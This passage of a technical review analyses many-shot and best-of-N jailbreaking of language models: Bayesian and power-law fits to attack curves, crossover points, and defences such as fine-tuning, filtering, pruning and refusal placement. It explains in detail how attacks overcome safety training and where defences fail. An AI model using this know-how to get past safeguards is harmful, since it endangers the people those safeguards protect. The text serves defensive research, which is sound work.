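The discount comes from the power law. For an ideal learner, N examples that all match the persona would supply N units of evidence. But Anil and colleagues, among others, had found that the NLL of each successive example falls only as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example has an NLL of A/n^α above the floor and sum these values from 1 to N, which gives approximately A N^(1−α)/(1−α). Dividing this by the ideal learner's N gives a discount factor proportional to N^(−α). Multiplying N units of evidence by that factor leaves γ N^(1−α). The method comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers that applied it to a network's training data rather than to examples in a prompt.

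With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the first example raises the log odds by 0.5 and the hundredth by only 0.09. A plausible reason for this decline is that examples overlap. After 99 answers in the voice of a psychopath, another one adds little new information. But an ideal learner choosing between two fixed personas would count every independent example in full, so the decline suggests that either the examples are redundant or the model isn't an ideal learner.

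This α is best treated as one more adjustable number rather than as the exponent of the measured NLL curve, because Bigelow and colleagues fit it directly to the behaviour. The derivation treats the two as the same number, but a larger α means faster learning in the power law, while in the belief model, with γ fixed, it means that later examples count for less and the change comes later. The belief model also needs α to be below 1, because otherwise extra examples would add no evidence. Yet the NLLs on the personality questions spanned several powers of ten between 2 and 128 shots, and a power law that falls by even two powers of ten over that range has an exponent of 1.1.

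### The S-curve and the crossover point

The ordinary logistic function converts log odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Log odds of −6 correspond to a probability of 0.25%, log odds of 0 to 50%, and log odds of 6 to 99.75%. Moving from −6 to −4 therefore raises the probability by less than two percentage points, while moving from −1 to 1 raises it by 46. This is why evidence that accumulates steadily, or even at a declining rate, shows up in behaviour as a long quiet stretch, a rapid change and a plateau. (One equation in the paper has the opposite signs, apparently because an appendix defines the logistic function the other way round.)

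The crossover point is the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the trained one. It comes where the log odds are zero, so we can set the formula to zero and solve for N:

N* = (−(a m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In a hypothetical model with γ = 0.5, α = 0.3 and no push, N* is 12^(1/0.7), or about 35 shots, when b is −6. When b is −8, N* is 16^(1/0.7), or about 52 shots.

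| Shots | Probability with b = −6 | Probability with b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.29% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 41.5% | 8.8% |
| 64 | 96.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

At zero shots, the second model is more than seven times safer than the first, but an attacker needs only 50% more shots to overcome the difference. Without the discount, the crossover points would be 12 and 16 shots, so discounting helps the defender. It also makes a lower prior somewhat more valuable. Doubling b from −6 to −12 would double the crossover point without the discount, but with the discount, it multiplies the crossover point by 2.7, to about 94 shots.

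Pushing on the activations has the same effect as changing the prior. If a is 2, a push of strength 1 turns the second model in the table into the first, and the opposite push turns the first into the second. The effect on behaviour depends heavily on how close the model is to its crossover point. At 4 shots, the push from the first model to the second lowers the probability from 0.9% to 0.1%, a change that an ordinary test might miss. At 40 shots, the same push lowers it from 65% to 20%. A developer testing on short prompts could easily underrate such a push, or could miss a serious problem caused by a harmful change.

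### How the belief model fared

Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with the five sets of persona questions described earlier. They used 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots and, in the fits, 29 strengths of push. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. This gave 725 averages per persona, to which they fitted a, b, γ and α. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out neighbouring strengths of push, usually three at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's real behaviour, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

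| Model or task | Correlation, all results | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits likely from the start | 0.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong labels for financial news | 0.96 | – |

These results are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, especially the crossover points. A high correlation over all the results is easier to get than it looks, because many of the values lie on the plateau near 100%, so any S-shaped surface that rose in about the right place would do well. A correlation also ignores consistent errors of scale. The crossover test is harder to pass by accident because it covers the narrow region where behaviour changes.

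However, the test held out strengths of push, not prompt lengths. Every fit included prompts of up to 128 shots, so the test shows that the formula can estimate the effect of an untried strength. It doesn't show that the formula could predict the crossover at 50 shots from measurements of the first 16, which is the forecast a developer would most want.

The tests also cover a fairly narrow kind of behaviour. Nearly all the questions had yes/no answers that reveal which persona the model has adopted. The financial-news task had three labels, but Bigelow and colleagues still treated it as a choice between two ways of labelling. Free-text answers to dangerous requests are a much harder case, since a model can comply partly, or with one request and not the next. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, fitted the formula equally well but began to match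 the personas after only a few examples, which agrees with the finding that larger models learn faster from prompts.

The fits use averages over 100 prompts, so we can infer little from them about any single prompt. Two prompts with 40 examples each could have very different effects, depending on which examples they contain and in what order. An average is enough to estimate how often an attack will work across many conversations, but a system judging whether one conversation is dangerous would need more information.

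Steering was less reliable than the prompts. The formula assumes that the model represents a persona as a single direction in its activations, so that pushing twice as far has twice the effect on the log odds. This held only between roughly −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas and −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges the model's behaviour broke down and its answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no. The push usually worked in only one or a few layers, and on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues are unsure whether such models represent personas differently or whether the method of constructing the push was at fault. These failures are stronger evidence against a m as a general description of steering than against the part of the formula that deals with examples.

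*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar two-behaviour account to models that accept images, and predicted held-out success rates with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. Its formula has no discount, but its data suggest that it should have one. The first four harmful image examples raised GPT-5.4's log odds of a harmful answer by about 1.0, and the next four raised them by less than half that.

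### Does a good fit make a model Bayesian?

Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit the same curves equally well. A more basic problem is that we can rewrite any rising curve of probabilities in Bayesian terms. We convert each probability into log odds, call the value at zero shots the prior, and call everything added after that the evidence. This is uninformative unless someone specifies in advance how the evidence should grow. Bigelow and colleagues do specify this, but they took the discount from the observed power law and then fitted its strength to the data. Their model therefore assumes the way in-context learning slows down and cannot explain it.

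The belief model doesn't fully reproduce the power law either, because its NLL falls faster and faster on log-log axes at high shot counts. In the invented case with b = −6, the local slope is about 0.1 between one shot and four but about 8 between 64 and 128, whereas a power law would keep it constant. This steepening is hard to see in a plot of probabilities, where 99.9% and 99.99% look the same, and averaging over questions of different difficulty would reduce it. Measuring the NLL on very long prompts would be a good way to choose between the accounts.

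The additive effect of steering is better evidence, because the formula could have failed to fit it. If steering had helped a great deal at 5 shots and not at all at 50, no value of a would have made the formula fit. But many non-Bayesian systems, even ones as simple as logistic regression, also add up influences and pass the total through a logistic function.

More direct tests have mostly gone against the Bayesian hypothesis. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner should expect its next forecast to equal its current one on average, which is called the martingale property. A learner that expected to become more confident ought to be more confident already. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate this property. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with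 more data as Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that the hypothesis is false.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state probabilities and revise them as evidence arrived. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but came much closer to following it when they could reason and run code, and could then approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families and found that larger and more capable models made updates closer to those Bayes' rule requires. So the Bayesian description may become more accurate as models improve, although a probability that a model works out and states is different from the "belief" that Bigelow and colleagues infer from its yes/no answers.

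Models can strictly violate Bayesian rules and still fit a Bayesian formula well on average. Filbry and colleagues review earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and that they are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random prompts, so these position effects would largely have cancelled out. The most reasonable reading is that Bayesian formulas usefully summarize how models behave over many prompts but are a poor guide to what happens inside them.

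The most worrying prediction, that enough examples will overcome any prior, follows only if complying and refusing are the sole possibilities. Someone who read 200 exchanges in which an assistant helped with crimes might suspect that an attacker had written them. If a model included this as a third possibility, under which such exchanges are just as likely but the right response is still to refuse, more examples would not make a genuine switch to compliance any more likely relative to an attack. Suppose the model initially assigned an attack 100 times the probability of a genuine switch. However long the prompt, the odds between the two would stay at 100 to 1, and the model would comply about 1% of the time. The two-task law cannot represent this possibility, because each of its tasks gives the final answer the same probability as it gave the examples.

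## Does more safety training flatten the curve?

Safety training can make harmful answers rarer on short prompts and still give little protection against long ones. If the floor K is zero, the NLL falls to a target T at

n = (C/T)^(1/α)

shots, so multiplying C by a factor f multiplies the shots an attacker needs by f^(1/α). With α = 0.5, as in the earlier invented example, doubling C quadruples the number, which may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts. But maximum prompt length grew about 2,500-fold over 2023, and C would have had to grow fiftyfold to cancel that out. Bringing α close to zero would protect a model at any realistic length, and so would a high enough floor.

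Still, raising the intercept has a larger effect on the number of shots needed when the line is already fairly flat. In the earlier illustration for harmful requests, the NLL falls from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64, which gives an exponent of about 0.08 if there is no floor. At that exponent, raising C by only 10% more than triples the shots needed. But Anil and colleagues point out that attackers can lower the intercept by adding a second jailbreak, which would shorten the required prompt just as sharply.

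### Training that raised only the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through the two usual stages of training, supervised learning (in which a model imitates good answers) and reinforcement learning. Both stages made insults less likely on short prompts, but the NLL still fell at about the same rate as before when the number of shots increased. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on requests about deception. The researchers write in the main text that training raises the intercept, which is correct on the NLL scale, but in one figure caption they write that training lowers it.

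Reinforcement learning can change how widely a model spreads its probability over different wordings, which alone could make a prepared answer less likely. Because the rise during reinforcement learning was large, Anil and colleagues ran further experiments to rule out this effect as the main cause.

The researchers then trained models against the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples and tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement-learning version, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attack prompts of up to ten shots. Both versions raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. Using attack prompts for up to half of the reinforcement-learning prompts did not qualitatively change the result.

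The supervised training flattened only one curve, for harmless answers after harmless examples. The model already gave such answers without any examples, so adding examples made no difference. A flat curve therefore doesn't always mean that a model has stopped learning from its prompt.

Anil and colleagues also saw no significant change in the floor K, but they could easily have missed one. A curve that falls from 560 to 400 over 64 shots passes through 473 at eight shots if the floor is zero and through 468 if the floor is 200. Telling these two curves apart would take very precise measurements or much longer prompts.

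### A lower prior or different knowledge?

In the Bayesian account, training that only lowers the prior for complying would delay the attack without stopping it. Arora and colleagues tested whether training works this way on their small models of five artificial text sources. They fine-tuned each model on one source and then used examples in the prompt to bring back the others.

Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly shifted the prior towards the favoured source and left the models' knowledge of each source largely unchanged. The shift came abruptly after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. If that holds for full-sized models, developers will have to increase safety training as models grow to get the same effect. But the largest model tested had only about 114 million weights, so this is a big extrapolation.

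Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead changed what the models had learned about every source. It even made correct outputs from the favoured source less likely. This drop is a known side effect of DPO, and probably happens because DPO rewards the gap between the two answers' probabilities and not the probability of the preferred answer itself. So whether safety training changes only the prior seems to depend on the training method.

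Training also made the curves harder to fit. The power law's error was 0.027 on the original models, 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the Bayesian law fit about as badly. Conclusions about which parameter training changed are less reliable when the fit is this much worse.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The instruct version had lower priors for harmful requests and for three malign personality traits, but the posterior still approached certainty with enough examples. They conclude that the training made harmful behaviour less probable initially but no harder to learn from a prompt.

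This conclusion is plausible, but it follows partly from the formula. The two-task law guarantees this result for a long enough prompt, so the only new finding is that it happened within the prompt lengths tested. The instruct version also generally learned better from examples than the base version, except on the harmful requests, where training may have done more than lower the prior.

### Training that flattened the slope

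The best evidence against a fixed exponent comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 shots, each ending in an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

They also tried filtering the input. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a developer can strip these markers from the user's input, so an attacker has to invent substitute labels for the speakers. Half of the attacks in the training data used such labels.

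The table gives the slope, per doubling of shots, of the line that Ackerman and Panickssery fitted to the logarithm of the NLL. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as the number of examples grows.

| Test set | Filtering only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
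| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets, including two with requests from sources outside the training data. On the longest prompts, the share of inappropriate answers to harmful requests fell from 21–46% to 1–4%. For insults, it fell from 96–97% to 0–3%.

For harmful requests, filtering alone also flattened the slopes and cut inappropriate answers to 1% or less. For insults, it raised the NLL without changing the slope, and the model still insulted users 54–73% of the time. In the 2024 experiments, unfamiliar speaker labels made the attack slightly stronger. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to interpret invented labels. If so, filtering would help less with a more capable model.

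Fine-tuning changed the slope in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments but not in those of Anil and colleagues in 2024. They attribute the change to training examples with invented labels, without which the model did not generalize beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts seems at least as likely a reason. Ackerman and Panickssery's training attacks were as long as the longest ones they tested, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. The newer result is good evidence that training can flatten the curve over the prompt lengths it covers, but weak evidence about longer prompts.

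On the first set of harmful requests, the line still slopes downward, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin again at around 256 shots, which they describe as about four times more text than fits in the model's context window. But Chen and colleagues later ran the same model with 256 shots, so an attacker could too.

The straight-line fit also has no floor term K, so a flatter slope could come from either a smaller exponent, which only slows the attack, or a higher K.

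Fine-tuning appears to have harmed ordinary in-context learning only slightly, though the test was narrow. The model was given up to 64 examples and no instructions, and had to work out how to turn a string of ones and zeros into a matching string of "evens" and "odds". The fine-tuned version did essentially as well as the original. A task less similar to the number puzzles in its training, such as classifying text from many examples, would have been a better check.

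Fine-tuning mostly preserved the model's other abilities too. The two versions' scores on a conversation benchmark, 7.73 and 7.85, were not significantly different, and the fine-tuned one refused fewer harmless requests. The clearest decline was in long, harmless conversations. When two AI judges compared replies side by side, they chose the original model's 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18–23%, apparently because of its style.

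Activation steering worked less well for Ackerman and Panickssery. It was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning as well. Another variant of fine-tuning, which also trained the model to predict the harmful replies in the prompt, was very effective at flattening the slope. They dropped it because the model might have learned to give such replies itself.

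Meta had tried something similar before releasing the model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company reports that it fine-tuned on safe answers that follow unsafe examples, and that this neutralized even 256-shot attacks. Later tests of the 8B version seem to conflict with that claim. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they helped with a harmful request, and the average rose from 0.08 with no examples to 0.46 with 128. Meta's training may not have carried over to the prompts that other teams used, or may have worked better on larger models.

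### Removing weights

Orgad and colleagues intervened more directly by setting around 0.0005–0.001% of the weights to zero. They picked weights that contributed heavily to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They found these weights using answers from models jailbroken by other means, so the intervention was not tailored to many-shot prompts. The table gives average harmfulness scores on 400 HarmBench requests, using the highest score from three attempts at each.

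| Shots | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Qwen 2.5 14B, original | Qwen 2.5 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.015 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 |

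The pruned Qwen model's scores stayed close to zero throughout, and a larger Qwen model behaved similarly. This is consistent with the high floor a defender would hope for, but scores alone can't establish that there is one.

The Llama results show why testing only short prompts can be misleading. With four examples, the pruned version looked more than 30 times safer than the original, but with 16 it was no safer. Its score then levelled off at a little over half the original's. In Bayesian terms, pruning seems to have lowered both the starting level of harmfulness and its ceiling.

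Pruning also made the models refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice. Of the general abilities tested, instruction following declined the most.

### Changing the prompt

Developers can also add text to the prompt without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on 205-shot prompts about deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. They did not measure whether the warnings would make the model worse in ordinary use.

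The Bayesian account gives one reason why a few refusals achieve so little. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, each harmful example adds to the log odds of a harmful answer and each benign example subtracts from them. A fixed number of benign examples therefore has the same effect as lowering the prior, and an attacker can cancel that effect by adding more harmful examples. To keep the odds steady, a developer would have to add benign examples in proportion to the length of the attack.

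When Zhang and colleagues added eight benign examples to every prompt, the average benchmark score of one 30-billion-weight model fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and that of a 2-billion-weight model fell from 59.2 to 56.1. They therefore use a separate detector to estimate the risk of each request first. The system adds benign examples only in borderline cases, answers clearly harmless requests as usual, and refuses clearly harmful ones. This avoids most of the drop in scores but makes the defence depend heavily on the detector.

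The formula leaves out the order of the examples, which turns out to matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues added a single refusal to 32-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and varied its position:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

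Under the two-task law, all three positions would have the same effect. The result may explain why the warnings in the 2024 test worked so much better than the refusals, because the refusals appeared only before the harmful examples, while the warnings appeared before and after them.

With the refusal at the end, attacks succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on Llama from 32 to 256 shots, and at most 2.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The defence barely changed how often Llama refused harmless requests (9.2% on one test, against 9.0% without it). MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, let 25.0% of the 32-shot attacks through and raised refusals on the same test to 28.0%.

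This is the most impressive result among the prompt defences, but Chen and colleagues mainly tested the defence against existing attacks, and an attacker who knew that a refusal would follow the request might get around it. They also measured success rates rather than NLLs, so a flat line up to 256 shots doesn't guarantee safety at 2,000.

Giving a model more time to reason may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems and a block of text they were told to ignore, which the attack filled with examples of wrong answers, such as always replying 42. The attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models used more computing power to reason, without any training against the attack.

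This was an easier test than a standard many-shot jailbreak, because it was clear which text the models should ignore and each problem had one correct answer. With real misuse requests, it is often unclear whether an answer breaks the rules. Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning on such requests did not reliably stop a different attack, in which another language model kept rewording the request. Many-shot prompts had little effect on these requests, so the experiment is a poor test of whether reasoning flattens the curve there.

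## How well do the fitted curves predict new cases?

These experiments tested most defences on prompts of 256 shots or fewer, so any claim about longer prompts depends on extrapolating a fitted curve. Most published evidence on many-shot curves shows how well they fit existing data, rather than how well they predict new cases. Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossover points for untried steering strengths, but the other forecasts come mainly from small artificial models or from a related attack that repeats a request many times instead of lengthening the prompt.

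### Four formulas for the same curves

Arora and colleagues compared the power law, the bounded power law and their own Bayesian law with a fourth formula, the logistic:

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

This is the same as the bounded power law, except that α applies only to n/n_c and not to the 1 as well. (The paper's summary table gives α the opposite sign, which would make the curve rise.) Each formula's score is its typical error in predicting a probability, divided by the average measured probability, so a score of 0.05 means a typical error of about 5% of that average.

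For the small models trained on artificial text, each formula was fitted first to the whole curve, then only to its beginning, with the rest used as a test. The table gives the average errors.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
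| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All of it (no prediction) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The Bayesian law best predicts the rest of a curve from its first 5%, which is the most useful forecast. On a curve of 200 shots, that means predicting the last 190 from the first ten. The Bayesian law also did better in a second set of models with a different training schedule, where it scored 0.047 and the power law 0.073 (lower is better). But the Bayesian law's lead disappears once the fit includes 10% of the curve.

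The Bayesian law's lead also depends on which version is used. The version in the table requires some of its parameters to be equal. Without that restriction, the law fits the whole curve about as well as any formula (0.027) but makes the worst predictions from the first 5% (0.182). A third version, which sets a different group of parameters equal, scores 0.060, hardly better than the power law. So the lead probably comes as much from having few adjustable parameters as from Bayesian reasoning. The logistic and bounded formulas each have one more parameter per curve than the power law, and with so few points to fit, an extra parameter can easily fit noise.

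Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven real models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, this time using only whole curves. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic formula, 0.163 for the Bayesian, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the small one between the logistic and Bayesian formulas was. About two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst formulas comes from one model, Gemma 7B, on one set of questions.

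Every model's curves fitted worst on the harmful requests, usually by a wide margin. Compliance with these requests is also the behaviour that matters most to developers. Averaged over the seven models, the errors on harmful requests were between 0.62 and 0.66, compared with about 0.05 on the psychopathy questions. For one small Gemma model, the typical error was larger than the average probability. Some of this is due to the scoring method, because dividing by a small average makes an error look large. The measurements also covered only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, and a model can comply without using it.

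These comparisons don't settle the true form of the curve. When n is far above n_c, the bounded and logistic formulas both reduce to an ordinary power law with a floor, so a tie among those three doesn't show which is right for long prompts. The Bayesian law differs there because its NLL approaches the floor exponentially, but Arora and colleagues scored errors in probability, where this difference is barely visible. They suggest that their law could help predict safety failures in long conversations before they happen, but they have not tried such a forecast on a real model.

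### Adding model size

Developers would also like to predict a large model's curve from those of smaller ones, as OpenAI did with pretraining loss. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a formula with two variables, the number of shots n and the number of weights N:

NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces the floor K and shrinks as the model grows. A larger model therefore has a lower floor but learns from examples at the same rate, because α_n does not depend on N.

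The difference in NLL between two models is therefore the same at every prompt length. If the size term is 3 for a small model and 1 for a large one, and the shots term falls from 4 to 1 as the prompt grows, then the small model's NLL falls from 7 to 4 and the large model's from 5 to 2. Extra examples can partly make up for the small model's size, but they cannot bring its NLL below 3.

The formula fitted two harmless question sets well, one on common misconceptions and one of school mathematics problems, for models with up to 52 billion weights. It did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three sets that concerned bad behaviour. This is not surprising, because larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, which the formula rules out.

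Anil and colleagues report no test on a model size left out of the fit. Their plots show four sizes, and the size term has three adjustable numbers, so it could match the heights of four curves fairly well even if its form were wrong. The good fits are better evidence that the curves have the same shape at every size. The researchers also write that their power laws can be used to forecast how long a prompt an attack will need, but the only evidence they give is the quality of the fits.

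### How averaging can create a power law

An average can follow a power law even when none of the individual cases does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when someone repeats a request in separate conversations and needs only one of the attempts to succeed. Earlier experiments had found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. Once failures are rare, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate.

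The finding is puzzling at first because the failure rate for any single request should fall exponentially with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which halves with every attempt when p = 0.5.

The explanation is that some requests are much harder than others. In the simplest case, the success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is

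average failure rate = 1/(k + 1)

This is a power law with an exponent of 1 once k is large. Each request stays equally hard throughout, but the easy ones succeed early, so those that remain are harder on average. Among the remaining requests, the average chance of success on the next try is one in three after one failed attempt and one in 101 after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed more generally that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. When requests are more heavily concentrated near p = 0, b is smaller and the average failure rate falls more slowly.

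The theory agrees with data from 159 HarmBench requests to several commercial and open models, and from 128 mathematics problems. In both datasets, failure rates on individual items fell exponentially as the number of attempts increased. The average failure rates generally followed power laws, except that Llama 3 8B's average on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request to this model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline in its average failure rate.

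The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as the model, so two developers could measure quite different exponents on the same model just by choosing different questions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that its fitted numbers may change if the mix of requests does.

### When the hardest request takes over

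A real test set has a finite number of requests. After enough attempts, the hardest one accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, so from then on the average failure rate falls exponentially, as the rate for that request does. The table compares average failure rates in three invented cases.

| Attempts | One request with a 50% chance | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Ten requests with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% |
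|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 30 | Almost 0% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 1.0% | 0.06% |

Up to ten attempts, the failure rate for the set of ten requests is hard to tell apart from the power law. By 100 attempts, it is about 17 times lower than the power law predicts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found this pattern in real jailbreak tests with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. When Biroli tested random subsets of the requests, the curve turned exponential sooner for smaller subsets, which is good evidence that the change came from the size of the test set and not from the model.

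Even before the change, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Biroli's explanation is that requests vary in difficulty, but with too few nearly impossible ones to sustain a true power law. A straight line fitted over a short range would not have shown this rise.

When the curve turns exponential also depends on which judge scores the answers. For one model with 3 billion weights, the hardest request began to dominate the curve after roughly 100 attempts with a lenient automated judge. With a stricter judge, the fitted formula predicts the change at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because a human audit agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's harmful labels but with 79% of the stricter judge's.

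*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a different explanation, in which adversarial text added to the prompt changes the success rate's growth from slow polynomial to exponential. Both effects could be real, but since a small test set can produce a change to exponential growth by itself, researchers would need to rule that out before attributing the change to the attack.

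### Attempts and shots

These results do not necessarily apply to many-shot prompting. When someone repeats a request, each attempt starts a new conversation, so earlier attempts don't affect the model's chance of complying. In many-shot prompting, all the shots go into one prompt, and each one can change that chance.

The same arithmetic could still be at work. Suppose that the NLL for each question approaches its floor exponentially, as the two-task Bayesian law predicts, with a gap of A e^(−rn) after n shots. If the speed r varies evenly between 0 and R from one question to another, the average gap is

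A (1 − e^(−Rn)) / (Rn)

For large n this is close to A/(Rn), a power law with an exponent of 1. A different spread of speeds would give a different exponent, so averaging could also produce the shallower slopes that Anil and colleagues measured.

Nobody appears to have shown that this happens with shots. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) traces the smooth fall in pretraining loss to many separate steps, in each of which the model learns a particular token. The overall curve depended mainly on when these steps happened and much less on their individual shapes. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a simple theoretical learner has an exponential curve if all the situations it must master are equally common, and a power-law curve if a few are common and a long tail of others is rare.

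Averaging doesn't always produce a power law, however. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems learn from real-world environments, jagged curves for single tasks averaged into a smooth S-shape on a logarithmic time scale. So even if averaging shapes the many-shot curve, we would still need to know how the questions differ to predict the result.

The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents in Claude 2.0, which is mild evidence against averaging as the whole explanation. Averaging alone would produce this only if the four sets of questions had similar spreads of speeds. That is possible, since Anil and colleagues built the sets in much the same way, but it would be something of a coincidence.

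Plotting each question separately would largely settle whether the power law comes from averaging across questions. If the individual curves bend downwards on log-log axes while their average stays straight, averaging is responsible. In that case, the exponent would be a poor predictor for any particular request, and a developer could change it without making the model any safer by adding a few test questions on which the model is hard to jailbreak.

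### Forecasts checked against real data

Researchers have tested forecasts for repeated attempts much more thoroughly than forecasts for shots. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The most common method, which fits a straight line on log-log axes and extends it, did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%.

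Kazdan and colleagues give four reasons. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others, although the usual fit treats them all alike. The data may also not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only after many attempts. As an example of this last problem, suppose that the failure rate is

0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2

The dominant term changes from the first to the second as k grows. A straight line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 1.3%. Many-shot fits also have the problems of overlapping data and short ranges.

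A better method is to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests and calculate the average from that. Kazdan and colleagues do this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and make more of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their predictions were generally the closest to the real results. Feng and colleagues use a similar approach to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

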